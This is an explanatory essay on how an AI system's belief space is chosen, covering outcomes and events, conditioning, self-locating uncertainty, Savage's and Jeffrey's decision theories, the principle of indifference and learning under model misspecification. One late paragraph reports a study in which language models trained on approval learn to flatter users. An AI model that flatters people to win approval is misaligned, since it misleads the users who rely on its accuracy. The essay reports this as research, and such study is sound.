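# Which possibilities an AI system's beliefs range over: outcomes and self-location

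## What a belief space is and why an AI system needs one

An AI system that reasons with probabilities has to spread them over a set of possibilities. A weather program might use tomorrow's possible temperatures, a medical program might use the diseases that could explain a rash, and a general-purpose agent might use whole histories of the universe. The set of possibilities, together with the events built from them, is the system's *belief space*. Before any calculation starts, a designer has to list the possibilities or choose a rule that generates them, such as "every world that a computer could simulate".

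Choosing a belief space is easy for a narrow task. A program that plays a game with two dice needs only the 36 possible rolls. The choice is harder for an agent that acts in the open world, because its belief space may not include the true possibility. Even a complete description of the world may also leave open which part of that world the agent is. For example, if its operators run several copies of it, the agent may not know which copy it is.

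Designers who specify an AI system's goals still need to specify which possibilities its beliefs range over. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers defining the problem of machine intelligence by writing the agent's preferences as numbers and computing the expected score from running it. An expected score is an average over possibilities, so the paper points out that this definition also needs a set of possible realities, a probability distribution over them and a way to score the agent in each.

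### Outcomes, events and a prior

The standard mathematics comes from Andrei Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950), first published in German in 1933. The book starts with a set of "elementary events", which most people now call *outcomes*. Each outcome is one fully specified possibility, and exactly one of them happens. In Kolmogorov's example of two coin tosses, the four outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT.

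An *event* is a set of outcomes. "The two tosses match" is the set {HH, TT}, and "at least one head" is {HH, HT, TH}. An event happens when the actual outcome belongs to it. Events can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", as sentences can. "The tosses match and show at least one head" is {HH}, and "the tosses do not match" is {HT, TH}. An *algebra* of events is a collection that contains the whole set, the empty set, and every combination of its members by "and", "or" and "not". It must contain these combinations because a system that can give a probability to rain and a probability to wind should also be able to give one to rain with wind. Four outcomes yield 2⁴ = 16 events, because each outcome is either in an event or not, but an algebra can contain fewer. A system that records only whether the tosses matched needs only four events: the empty set, {HH, TT}, {HT, TH} and the whole set.

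A probability assignment gives each event in the algebra a number, subject to three rules. No event has a negative probability. The whole set of outcomes has probability 1. If two events share no outcome, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The *prior* is the assignment a system has before it receives any evidence. For two tosses of a fair coin, the natural prior gives each of the four outcomes probability 1/4, so "the tosses match" has probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

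One argument that degrees of belief should obey these rules is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its denial, which add up to more than 100%. She will therefore pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100 whether or not the claim is true. This is a practical reason to obey the rules, and some philosophers want a reason that has to do with truth. They argue that for any assignment of degrees of belief that breaks the rules, some other assignment is more accurate however things turn out.

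Neither argument bears on what the outcomes should be. Kolmogorov wrote that the mathematics does not depend on what the elements of the set represent. In applications, he included "all the variants which we regard a priori as possible" and left the user of the theory to decide which those are. For an AI system, a designer or a rule has to determine which variants count as possible.

### What evidence can change

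Evidence enters as an event that the system now takes to have happened. The standard way to respond is *conditioning*. For any event X and evidence E, the new probability of X is

P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

To update, the system sets the probability of every outcome that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. If someone reports that the two tosses showed at least one head, the probability of TT falls to zero and those of HH, HT and TH each rise from 1/4 to 1/3. The probability that the tosses match falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

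A longer example shows the method's limits. Suppose a diagnostic program has to find out why a website is down. Its designer listed four causes, treated them as mutually exclusive, and gave no weight to the possibility of an intruder. The program finds that the power light is on, which rules out a power failure, and that a network test succeeds, which rules out a cut cable.

| Cause on the list | Prior | After the power light | After the network test |
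|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Cut network cable | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Power failure | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder deleted system files | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When power failure is ruled out, conditioning divides its 0.20 between the disk and the cable in proportion to their existing probabilities, so their ratio stays at 5 to 3. After the network test, the program is certain that the disk is full. The actual cause is an overheated processor, which is not on the program's list. Both observations were correct and so was the arithmetic, but the program has assigned all of its probability to the only listed cause that remained. If it now checks the disk and finds it half empty, it cannot update by conditioning, because it gave that observation probability zero and the formula would require dividing by zero.

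Three separate choices contributed to that failure, and they are easy to confuse: which possibilities are on the list, which of them get positive weight, and how much weight each one gets.

Overheating fell at the list. It had no probability, not even zero, so no observation could raise it.

The intruder was on the list but had zero weight, so it was outside what statisticians call the *support*, the part of the list with positive weight. If an intruder had been the real cause, the program would have got stuck in the same way, even though its designer had thought of intruders, because zero times any factor is zero. This is easy to fix for the intruder by moving 0.01 to it from the disk. After the two checks, the disk is then at 0.98 and the intruder at 0.02, and finding the disk half empty raises the intruder to 1. That is the right answer if there was an intruder, but if the processor overheated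 it is a second confident mistake, because giving positive weight to everything on the list doesn't help with causes that aren't on it. When the possibilities are models of the world, the ones with positive weight make up the system's *hypothesis class*.

The conclusion also depends on the prior weights. If all four causes start at 0.25, the same two checks leave the disk and the intruder at 0.5 each, instead of 0.98 and 0.02. An operator might reasonably clear the disk under the original weights and call the security team under the equal ones. More data would settle this particular disagreement, but the prior can also determine whether a system learns from data at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Whether she should now be more confident that the next raven will be black depends on her prior, and with some priors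 that obey every rule of probability, she would never generalise from what she has seen.

When there are infinitely many outcomes, it is sometimes hard to avoid giving a listed possibility probability zero. Suppose a system is unsure how biased a coin is, and spreads its probability evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1. The probability of any interval is then its length, so the hypothesis that the chance is exactly 0.5 has probability zero. As Kolmogorov warned, an event with probability zero need not be impossible. The zero does little harm here, because the interval from 0.49 to 0.51 has probability 0.02, and a long run of balanced tosses can raise that to nearly 1. On a short list like the diagnostic program's, however, a zero is permanent. Some philosophers hold that every logically consistent proposition should get a probability above zero, a norm called *Regularity*. The Stanford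 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that one can keep Regularity in the coin case by using infinitesimals, quantities above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

### One program on one server or three

So far every possibility has been a way for the world to be. The next example needs something more.

Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the operators run a program on server 1. If it lands tails, they run it on servers 1, 2 and 3. Every copy receives the same input, which describes this arrangement but leaves out the result of the toss, so no copy can tell from its input how the coin landed or where it is running.

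There are two possible worlds, Heads and Tails, and the fair coin gives each a probability of 1/2. But there are four positions that the program might occupy:

- H1: the coin landed heads, and this copy runs on server 1.
- T1: the coin landed tails, and this copy runs on server 1.
- T2: the coin landed tails, and this copy runs on server 2.
- T3: the coin landed tails, and this copy runs on server 3.

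Now suppose the operators tell every copy that the coin landed tails. Tails then has probability 1 on the list of worlds, and nothing on that list is left to find out. Each copy may still not know which server it is on, and this can matter. If the next message asks the copy on server 2 to delete its temporary files, each copy needs to know whether the request is addressed to it. This is *self-locating uncertainty*, uncertainty about who, where or when one is, and it can remain when every fact about the world is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) mentions a common comparison with someone who can draw the whole map but does not know where to put the "you are here" arrow. One of its examples is the philosopher John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed account of the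 library, but however much he reads, he may not realise that he is Lingens or that he is in that library.

Copying a person would create the same problem. *Questioning Self-Location*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes an imaginary experiment that destroys a person's body and leaves seven psychologically identical duplicates, each with hair a different colour of the rainbow. Each duplicate could wake up knowing all about the experiment and still need a mirror to learn its own hair colour.

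A list of worlds leaves out events about where this copy is. Two worlds give four events: neither, Heads, Tails, and either. None of them is "this copy runs on server 1". The nearest is "some copy runs on server 1", which is true in both worlds and so has probability 1 from the start. With the four positions as outcomes, there are 16 events, and "this copy runs on server 1" is {H1, T1}, which contains one position from each world. Tails is still an event, {T1, T2, T3}. Philosophers call each such position a *centred world*, a possible world with an individual and a time marked in it.

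The toss fixes the probabilities of the two worlds before any copy starts to run. Assigning a probability to each of the four positions requires a further rule, and several rival rules exist.

### The problem for an agent inside its world

Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda sketched a problem that involves both the missing possibility and the missing position, and Soares (2015) described it at greater length in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. Soares started from an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, which stands outside its environment and receives one bit from it at a time. Solomonoff's set-up specifies everything a designer must: any computable environment is possible, the predictor scores well by forecasting the next bit, and simpler environments count for more (the *universal prior*). A real agent, however, is made of the same stuff as its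 surroundings, and the computer that runs it is part of what it has to predict. Soares called the corresponding task for such an agent *naturalized induction* and found at least three open questions in it.

Testing an algorithm requires deciding which environments count as possible. Including every computable environment would be odd, since almost none of them contain the algorithm. One could keep only the environments that do, but that requires defining what it means for a world, described as one large computation, to contain a smaller one. Soares reported that attempts to make this precise had run into difficulty.

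Counting good and bad forecasts is enough to score an outside predictor. But an agent inside the world can build itself new sensors or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it is unclear whether it should get credit for that. The environment can also act on the agent's internals, and the boundary between the two can shift over time, so it is unclear whose forecasts to count.

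The designer has to choose a distribution over environments. Putting all the weight on a single environment would reward agents that have that environment built in, leaving them nothing to learn. Soares wanted the weights to favour simple worlds, as Solomonoff's do, but it is unclear how to measure the simplicity of "possible realities" when nobody has yet settled what kind of thing a possible reality is.

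Soares also required that, if the agent is to learn about the real world, "the set of environments must contain reality". The diagnostic program shows why he would want this, but it is hard to guarantee. One candidate is the set of everything a computer could run. The Standard Model, the current theory of particles and the forces between them other than gravity, seems computable to any finite precision, so there is some reason to think that this set contains our universe. But Soares noted that a few centuries ago reality looked Newtonian. A careful designer at that time might have listed every Newtonian world and missed the actual one. Mercury's orbit slowly turns around the Sun at a rate that Newton's theory does not account for. A system with only Newtonian worlds on its list could respond by moving weight to worlds with, say, an unseen planet close to the Sun, but it could never move weight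 to worlds that follow general relativity.

For a limited task, the list often doesn't need to contain reality exactly; Newtonian worlds are good enough for building bridges. But Soares had in mind an agent that could surpass its programmers' scientific knowledge, and building today's physics into that agent's list would be a mistake. The designer also can't check that the list is wide enough, because that would require the final physics, which nobody has. A wider list lowers the risk of leaving reality out, but even the set of all computable worlds includes reality only if the universe is computable.

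*Naturalized Induction*, a wiki article by Rob Bensinger and others, also separates the list of possibilities from their weights. It distinguishes the "problem of hypotheses", which covers what form hypotheses take and how widely they range, from the "problem of priors". The article divides naturalized induction into five subproblems: finding where approximations to Solomonoff-style ideal agents fail, choosing a formal language for hypotheses, deciding how exotic hypotheses may be (time travel is one example), setting priors over the links between an agent's internal representations and physical things, and working out how a reasoner should account for its own existence, including when there may be several copies of it.

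## How finely to divide the possibilities

The diagnostic program failed because its list left out the real cause. A list that covers every possibility can still mislead if it lumps together possibilities that call for different actions. "A disk fault" covers both a full disk and a broken one, but deleting old files helps only with the first. So a designer has to decide how finely to divide the possibilities, and two well-known theories of rational choice handle this differently.

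### Savage's small worlds

The older theory, from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), describes decisions using three concepts. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. States correspond to Kolmogorov's outcomes, and sets of states are events.

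Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

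If P(s) is the probability of state s, and u measures how good a consequence is, the expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine exactly one assignment of probabilities to the states, and a utility scale on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Choices can therefore reveal beliefs. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize presumably thinks heads more likely.

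The egg's two states can be divided into four if the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Similarly, "the brown egg is rotten" is one state in a world of only that egg, but it covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states in a world of that egg and eleven others. The smaller world includes all of these possibilities but ignores the distinctions between them.

The other extreme is what Savage called the *grand world*, in which a person chooses a plan for a whole life in light of every possible state. He thought this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical task, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People instead isolate *small worlds* and decide within those. Savage couldn't state criteria for choosing a small world and suspected it was a matter of judgement and experience. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that modern users of the theory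 ignore this restriction to small worlds and treat the theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. A faster computer would not entirely remove the restriction, because Savage also thought "the entire history of the universe" was too vague to serve as a list of states.

### A picnic with too few states

Savage imagined someone who is about to go on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Suppose a shopping program makes the choice. The suit is worth 10 if the picnic is near water and 0 if it is inland, the racket is worth 2 near water and 6 inland, and the two locations are equally likely. The program's designer used a single state, "there is a picnic", and entered the average values, 5 for the suit and 4 for the racket, so the program picks the suit.

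Then the organiser announces that the picnic will be inland. The racket is now worth 6 and the suit nothing, but the program still buys the suit. Its belief space has no event that corresponds to the announcement, so it has nothing to condition on. Splitting the state by location would fix this.

Savage thought the problem came from counting ownership of a suit as a consequence, when the consequences are things like "a refreshing swim with friends". But he admitted that this solution has limits. In another of his examples, Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible, and how good the convertible is depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. Something treated as a sure consequence in a small world is usually an act with uncertain results in the grand world.

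This can distort probabilities as well as choices. Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely, and the group picks the lake on 90% of hot days and 10% of cold ones. In a small world with two states, hot and cold, the prize for a correct bet is a bathing suit. On average the suit is worth 9 on a hot day and 1 on a cold day. A ticket that wins a suit if the day is hot is therefore worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and one that wins a suit if the day is cold is worth 0.5. An observer who assumes that a suit is always worth the same will infer that a hot day is nine times as likely as a cold one, and so has probability 0.9.

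Savage derived the general formula. If B is an event and the prize is being compared with getting nothing,

small-world probability of B = P(B) × (average value of the prize given B) / (average value of the prize),

which here is 0.5 × 9 / 5 = 0.9. Once the states also record the location, the observer can see why the suit tickets differ in value, and the probability of a hot day goes back to 0.5. The error can be costly. Offered either $10 if the day is cold or $5 if it is hot, someone who relies on the 0.9 takes the hot ticket, which is really worth $2.50, and turns down one worth $5.

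The error may be undetectable from within the small world. Savage constructed a small world with infinitely many states in which preferences obey all his axioms but the probabilities are still wrong. He called such a world a *pseudo-microcosm*. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by one, because $1,000 is normally worth the same whichever lottery number comes up. But he could not find a way to check the condition without taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he saw this as a reason for caution.

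Describing consequences in more detail creates a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* considers someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Since lemonade is better in hot weather, the consequence has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible way of attaching consequences to states, including one that attaches "I drink lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which the weather is cold. The more detailed the consequences, the more of these impossible acts the person has to rank. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, lists Savage's reliance on acts with the same consequence in every state as one of the theory's two main problems, along with its inability to handle small-world decisions.

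### Jeffrey's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided both problems in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by giving up the separation of states, acts and consequences. In his theory they are all propositions, such as "it rains" or "I buy the suit", and each proposition is a set of possible worlds. Every proposition that the agent considers possible has both a probability and a desirability. To find the desirability of a proposition p, divide it into cells p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, exactly one of which is true if p is true. Then

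Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p), summed over the cells.

Let p be "I buy the suit", with two cells for the location of the picnic.

| Cell | Probability given p | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near water | 0.50 | 10 | 5.00 |
| Inland | 0.50 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | **5.00** |

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that even Savage's refreshing swim is not a final result, because the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown. Suppose one swim in ten ends in cramp, and the first cell has desirability 11 without cramp and 1 with it.

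| Cell | Probability given p | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near water, no cramp | 0.45 | 11 | 4.95 |
| Near water, cramp | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Inland | 0.50 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | **5.00** |

The total is the same because the desirability of "near water" was already an average over its parts, 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. In general, if a cell c splits into a and b, then Des(c) = Des(a) × P(a | c) + Des(b) × P(b | c). Multiplying by P(c | p) turns P(a | c) into P(a | p) and P(b | c) into P(b | p), which gives the two terms that replace the old one. The cramp cell could be split again by whether the swimmer drowns, and the splitting could continue forever. An agent can stop at any point without reaching a complete description of the world.

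This guarantee covers only an agent whose desirabilities already take the finer possibilities into account. If the agent assigned 10 to "near water" without thinking about cramp, thinking about it could lower the figure and change the decision. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) treats this as a normal part of deliberation. It rejects Savage's ideal, in which making a hidden consideration explicit can never change the choice, and proposes that a reasoner should enlarge its small world over time and accept that its decisions may change.

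### What the agent's choices leave open

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that corresponds to Savage's, and his *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) explained it for philosophers. If an agent's ranking of propositions meets certain conditions, there are probabilities and desirabilities that fit Jeffrey's formula and reproduce the ranking. One condition is that when two propositions exclude each other, "one or the other" never ranks above both or below both. Another concerns a test for whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. They pass if the agent is still indifferent between them after each is joined by "or" to a third proposition that is better or worse. The condition requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition is used. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it".

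The theorem also requires that every proposition can be divided further, for instance by the result of an extra coin toss. Broome notes that no proposition then picks out a single world. A machine with finite memory can't represent endless divisions, but Joyce takes the theorem to require only that the agent's preferences could be extended to a richer set of propositions without inconsistency.

Unlike Savage's theorem, Bolker's usually doesn't determine a unique set of probabilities from an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent gives a dry weekend probability 0.4 and desirability 3, and a wet one probability 0.6 and desirability −2, so the average desirability is 0. If every proposition's desirability is above −4, we can multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + Des/4 and divide its desirability by the same factor without changing the agent's preferences. The probabilities of a dry and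 a wet weekend then become 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Dry weekend | Wet weekend | Average desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | probability 0.4, desirability 3 | probability 0.6, desirability −2 | 0 |
| Second version | probability 0.7, desirability 1.71 | probability 0.3, desirability −4 | 0 |

Both versions rank every proposition in the same order, so we couldn't distinguish them by any choice the agent makes. But they differ on whether the weekend is more likely to be dry or wet. The rescaling works as long as every proposition in the agent's ranking has a desirability above −4 on the first scale, because at −4 or below the factor would be zero or negative. If desirabilities have no limit in either direction, every such rescaling fails for some proposition, so the probabilities are unique.

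How much this matters depends on what one thinks beliefs are. Economists who think that only choices reveal beliefs have a reason to prefer Savage. Joyce thinks it is a mistake to derive the laws of belief from those of desire. Adding conditions on which propositions the agent finds more probable can restore uniqueness. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay about agents that are part of the world they reason about, favours Jeffrey's framework because it lets such an agent have beliefs about its own acts and doesn't require it to rank things it considers impossible. A designer who can set an AI system's probabilities directly doesn't have to infer them from its choices, but still has to decide what they should be.

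### Equal weights and the cube factory

The *principle of indifference* gives alternatives equal probability when there is no reason to expect one more than another. For example, each face of a die gets 1/6. These probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. If two coin tosses are divided into their four possible outcomes, each gets 1/4, and the probability that the tosses match is 1/2. If they are divided into "no heads", "one head" and "two heads", each gets 1/3, and the probability of a match is 2/3.

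The first list is the right one for coins, but not for everything in physics. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If every assignment of particles to states counts as a separate, equally likely case, there are four cases, and the particles share a state with probability 1/2. Photons behave as if there were only three equally likely cases, so they share a state with probability 2/3, while two electrons never share a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that nobody could have worked out in advance which way of counting applies to which particles. It also quotes Terrence Fine's objection that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle gives different answers for each. The same difficulty arises for positions within a world, and for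 programs, whose lengths depend on the programming language.

Dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't solve the problem, as an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot?

| Quantity treated as uniform | The same event in terms of that quantity | Probability |
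|---|---|---|
| Side, from 0 to 1 foot | side at most 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face, from 0 to 1 square foot | area at most 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume, from 0 to 1 cubic foot | volume at most 1/8 | 1/8 |

The three rows describe the same cubes. Dividing the range of sides and the range of volumes into a million equal slices each would still give the answers 1/2 and 1/8, because equal slices of volume are not equal slices of side. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, locates the difficulty in saying which propositions are similar enough to deserve equal weight. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), the standard mathematics of probability has no rigorous version of the principle, and so gives no way to separate valid uses of it from invalid ones.

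### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by applying it to whole problems. If two people face equivalent problems and know the same things, they should assign the same probabilities. The answer therefore can't depend on anything the problem leaves unspecified, such as the unit of length.

For the cubes, suppose that one person measures in feet and another in inches, and that neither has any idea of the scale. The only rule that stays the same when the units change gives equal probability to ranges with equal ratios, so a side between 1/4 and 1/2 is as likely as one between 1/2 and 1. This rule gives the same answer for sides, areas and volumes, as desired. But van Fraassen's cubes can be arbitrarily small, so there are infinitely many such ranges between 0 and 1, each half the size of the last, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't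 add up to 1. Setting a minimum side would solve this, but the problem doesn't specify one, and the answer depends on which is used. If the minimum is 1/4 foot, there are two ranges, and the probability of a side of at most 1/2 is 1/2. If it is 1/1,024 foot, there are ten ranges, nine of them below 1/2, and the probability is 0.9. The problem does specify a maximum of one foot, so it is also debatable whether the scale is unknown.

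Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, applied the method to an older puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Someone randomly draws a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that fits exactly inside the circle? Picking the two endpoints at random gives 1/3, picking the chord's distance from the centre evenly gives 1/2, and picking its midpoint evenly over the disc gives 1/4.

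Jaynes noted that the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so turning, enlarging or shifting the circle shouldn't change the answer. If turning it makes no difference, the chord's direction doesn't affect its probability. If enlarging it also makes no difference, the probability that a chord lies within distance r of the centre must be (r/R)^q, where R is the circle's radius and q is some positive number. If shifting it makes no difference either, q must be 1. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when it lies within R/2 of the centre, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes reported that an experiment confirmed this.

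*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) argues that this doesn't settle the matter, although many people accepted that it did. The paper derives all three classical answers from the same three symmetries. The answer depends on how the chord is selected, which the puzzle doesn't specify either. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, distinguishes two ways to resolve the paradox. One is to say that Bertrand treated several different questions as one, and the other is to show, as Jaynes tried to, that there is one question with one answer. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* lists defenders and critics of the principle and finds the dispute still open.

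Jaynes's method works best where there is an agreed symmetry, as with a prize hidden behind one of three doors. Many lists of possibilities have no such symmetry. No rotation or change of units turns a full disk into a cut cable, so the method gives the designer of the diagnostic program no reason to weight them equally, or to count "disk fault" as one possibility or two. For the cubes, knowing how the factory works would help. If a machine sets the side length at random, with every length equally likely, the answer is 1/2, but this depends on information about the factory that the list of possible cubes doesn't contain.

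## Possibilities the system has not thought of or cannot check

In the cube factory dispute, everyone agreed on which cubes were possible but disagreed about how much probability to give them. An AI system in the open world may face a harder problem, because its list of possibilities may leave out the truth. The list may also include mathematically impossible cases that the system hasn't yet had time to rule out.

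### Learning when the truth has no weight

The diagnostic program became certain of a full disk because two observations eliminated every other cause it gave weight to. Most evidence makes each hypothesis more or less probable without eliminating any, so a system can keep updating for years on a hypothesis class that leaves out the true process. Statisticians call such a class *misspecified*. A prior that gives the true process positive weight is said to contain a *grain of truth*, a condition that is especially hard to meet for agents that have to model themselves.

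Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a system considers only two hypotheses: that the chance of heads is 0.8, and that it is 0.99. It starts by giving each a probability of 1/2. In 100 tosses it sees 90 heads and 10 tails. That sequence has probability 0.8⁹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰ under the first hypothesis and 0.99⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ under the second, and the first probability is about 48,000 times the second. The system is now more than 99.99% sure that the chance of heads is 0.8.

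As a number, 0.99 is closer to 0.9 than 0.8 is. But someone who expects one tail in a hundred tosses should be astonished by ten. The measure of closeness that matters here is *relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(y) is the true probability of an observation y, and Q(y) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the relative entropy is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over the possible observations.

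The relative entropy is zero if the hypothesis matches the truth and positive otherwise. For this coin it is 0.037 for the 0.8 hypothesis and 0.144 for the 0.99 hypothesis. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short argument for why this quantity determines which hypothesis is favored in the long run. Each toss multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. Over many tosses, the average addition is the difference between the two relative entropies, here 0.108. The odds of 0.8 against 0.99 therefore grow by about 11% per toss on average, without limit.

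Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the system's probability ends up concentrated on whichever listed hypotheses have the lowest relative entropy from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends this result to classes of hypotheses that cannot be described with finitely many numbers.

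The system cannot tell from updating alone that both its hypotheses are wrong. After 1,000 tosses it will have seen about 900 heads, while a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads would give about 800, with a standard deviation of about 13. A statistician would reject both hypotheses. But conditioning only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, so the system becomes more certain of the one that fits the data better.

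Berk also showed that beliefs need not settle on one hypothesis. Suppose the coin is fair and the two hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 0.25 or 0.75, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, heads will typically be ahead or behind by about 100, which makes the system practically certain of one of the two false hypotheses. But heads and tails will keep overtaking each other, so the system will later become just as certain of the other hypothesis, and will keep switching forever.

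When the truth is not among a system's hypotheses, its predictions are harmed less than its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment, describes a guarantee that still holds in this case. If a predictor loses log₂(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p, then a Bayesian's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis it considers by at most log₂(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. With the 90% coin, the system therefore loses at most 1 bit more than the 0.8 hypothesis, however long the run. But the 0.8 hypothesis loses about 53 bits more than the truth over 1,000 tosses. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) derives the predictor with the best worst-case performance when the truth may lie outside the hypothesis class but inside some broader class,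 which someone still has to specify.

Demski and Garrabrant add that good prediction guarantees little else. If the true hypothesis is not among those the system considers, its estimates of an average can be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify what causes what. These errors matter once the system has to act. For example, a program might sell a product at either $6 or $10 and have two hypotheses about its customers.

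| | Chance of a sale at $6 | Chance of a sale at $10 | More profitable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1: strong demand | 0.8 | 0.6 | $10 |
| Hypothesis 2: weak demand | 0.6 | 0.3 | $6 |
| Truth | 0.8 | 0.3 | $6 |

At $6, the program sells to 80% of customers, which favours strong demand, so it raises the price to $10. At $10 it sells to 30%, which favours weak demand, so it lowers the price again. It charges $10 whenever its probability for strong demand exceeds 1/3, and the sales rate at that price then lowers that probability. In the long run it charges $10 about a third of the time and earns about $4.20 per customer, whereas always charging $6 would earn $4.80. More data won't help, because each hypothesis is right about one price and wrong about the other. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls a model correctly specified only if a single hypothesis matches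 the truth for every available action, so this model is misspecified.

Economists have studied such cycles for decades. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) credits Nyarko with discovering them, and also describes a spiral in which an overconfident agent's actions produce data that reinforce its mistake. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this kind of analysis to language models. They suppose that a model's hypotheses about its training feedback can't distinguish approval from accuracy. If the model flatters users, the approval it gets supports the belief that flattery is the right answer. They tested six model families, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Safe behaviour appeared only in narrow regions of the reward settings and did not increase steadily with the reward. They conclude that designers should shape what a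 model can believe as well as what it is rewarded for. Since the experiments measured behaviour, they support the predicted pattern more directly than they support the claim that these models hold beliefs of the assumed kind.

### "Something else"

Adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, which covers whatever the designer left out, makes the list complete, but the system can't update that hypothesis's probability in the usual way. Updating requires the *likelihood* of the evidence under each hypothesis, meaning the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. Demski and Garrabrant write that each hypothesis has to "clearly declare which probabilities it assigns to which observations", and a catch-all hypothesis doesn't assign any.

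Suppose the diagnostic program has ruled out the cable and the power supply, and assigns probability 0.9 to a full disk and 0.1 to something else. It then learns that the website went down during the hottest hour of the day. If a full disk is the cause, the probability of that timing is about 0.04, since a disk is about equally likely to fill up at any hour.

| What "something else" covers | Chance of failure in the hottest hour | New probability of "something else" |
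|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Faults unrelated to the time of day | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| A faulty update that runs only at night | 0 | 0 |

The correct likelihood for the catch-all is an average over all the possibilities it covers, weighted by how probable each one is. The program can't calculate this average because it has no list of those possibilities.

A designer can stipulate a likelihood for the catch-all. The catch-all then gains probability when every listed hypothesis predicts badly, which serves as a warning. Whether the warning works depends on the stipulated likelihood. For the 90% coin, a catch-all that treats every sequence of tosses as equally likely predicts worse than the 0.8 hypothesis, so it would never give a warning. Even with a warning, the system would have no guidance on how to respond.

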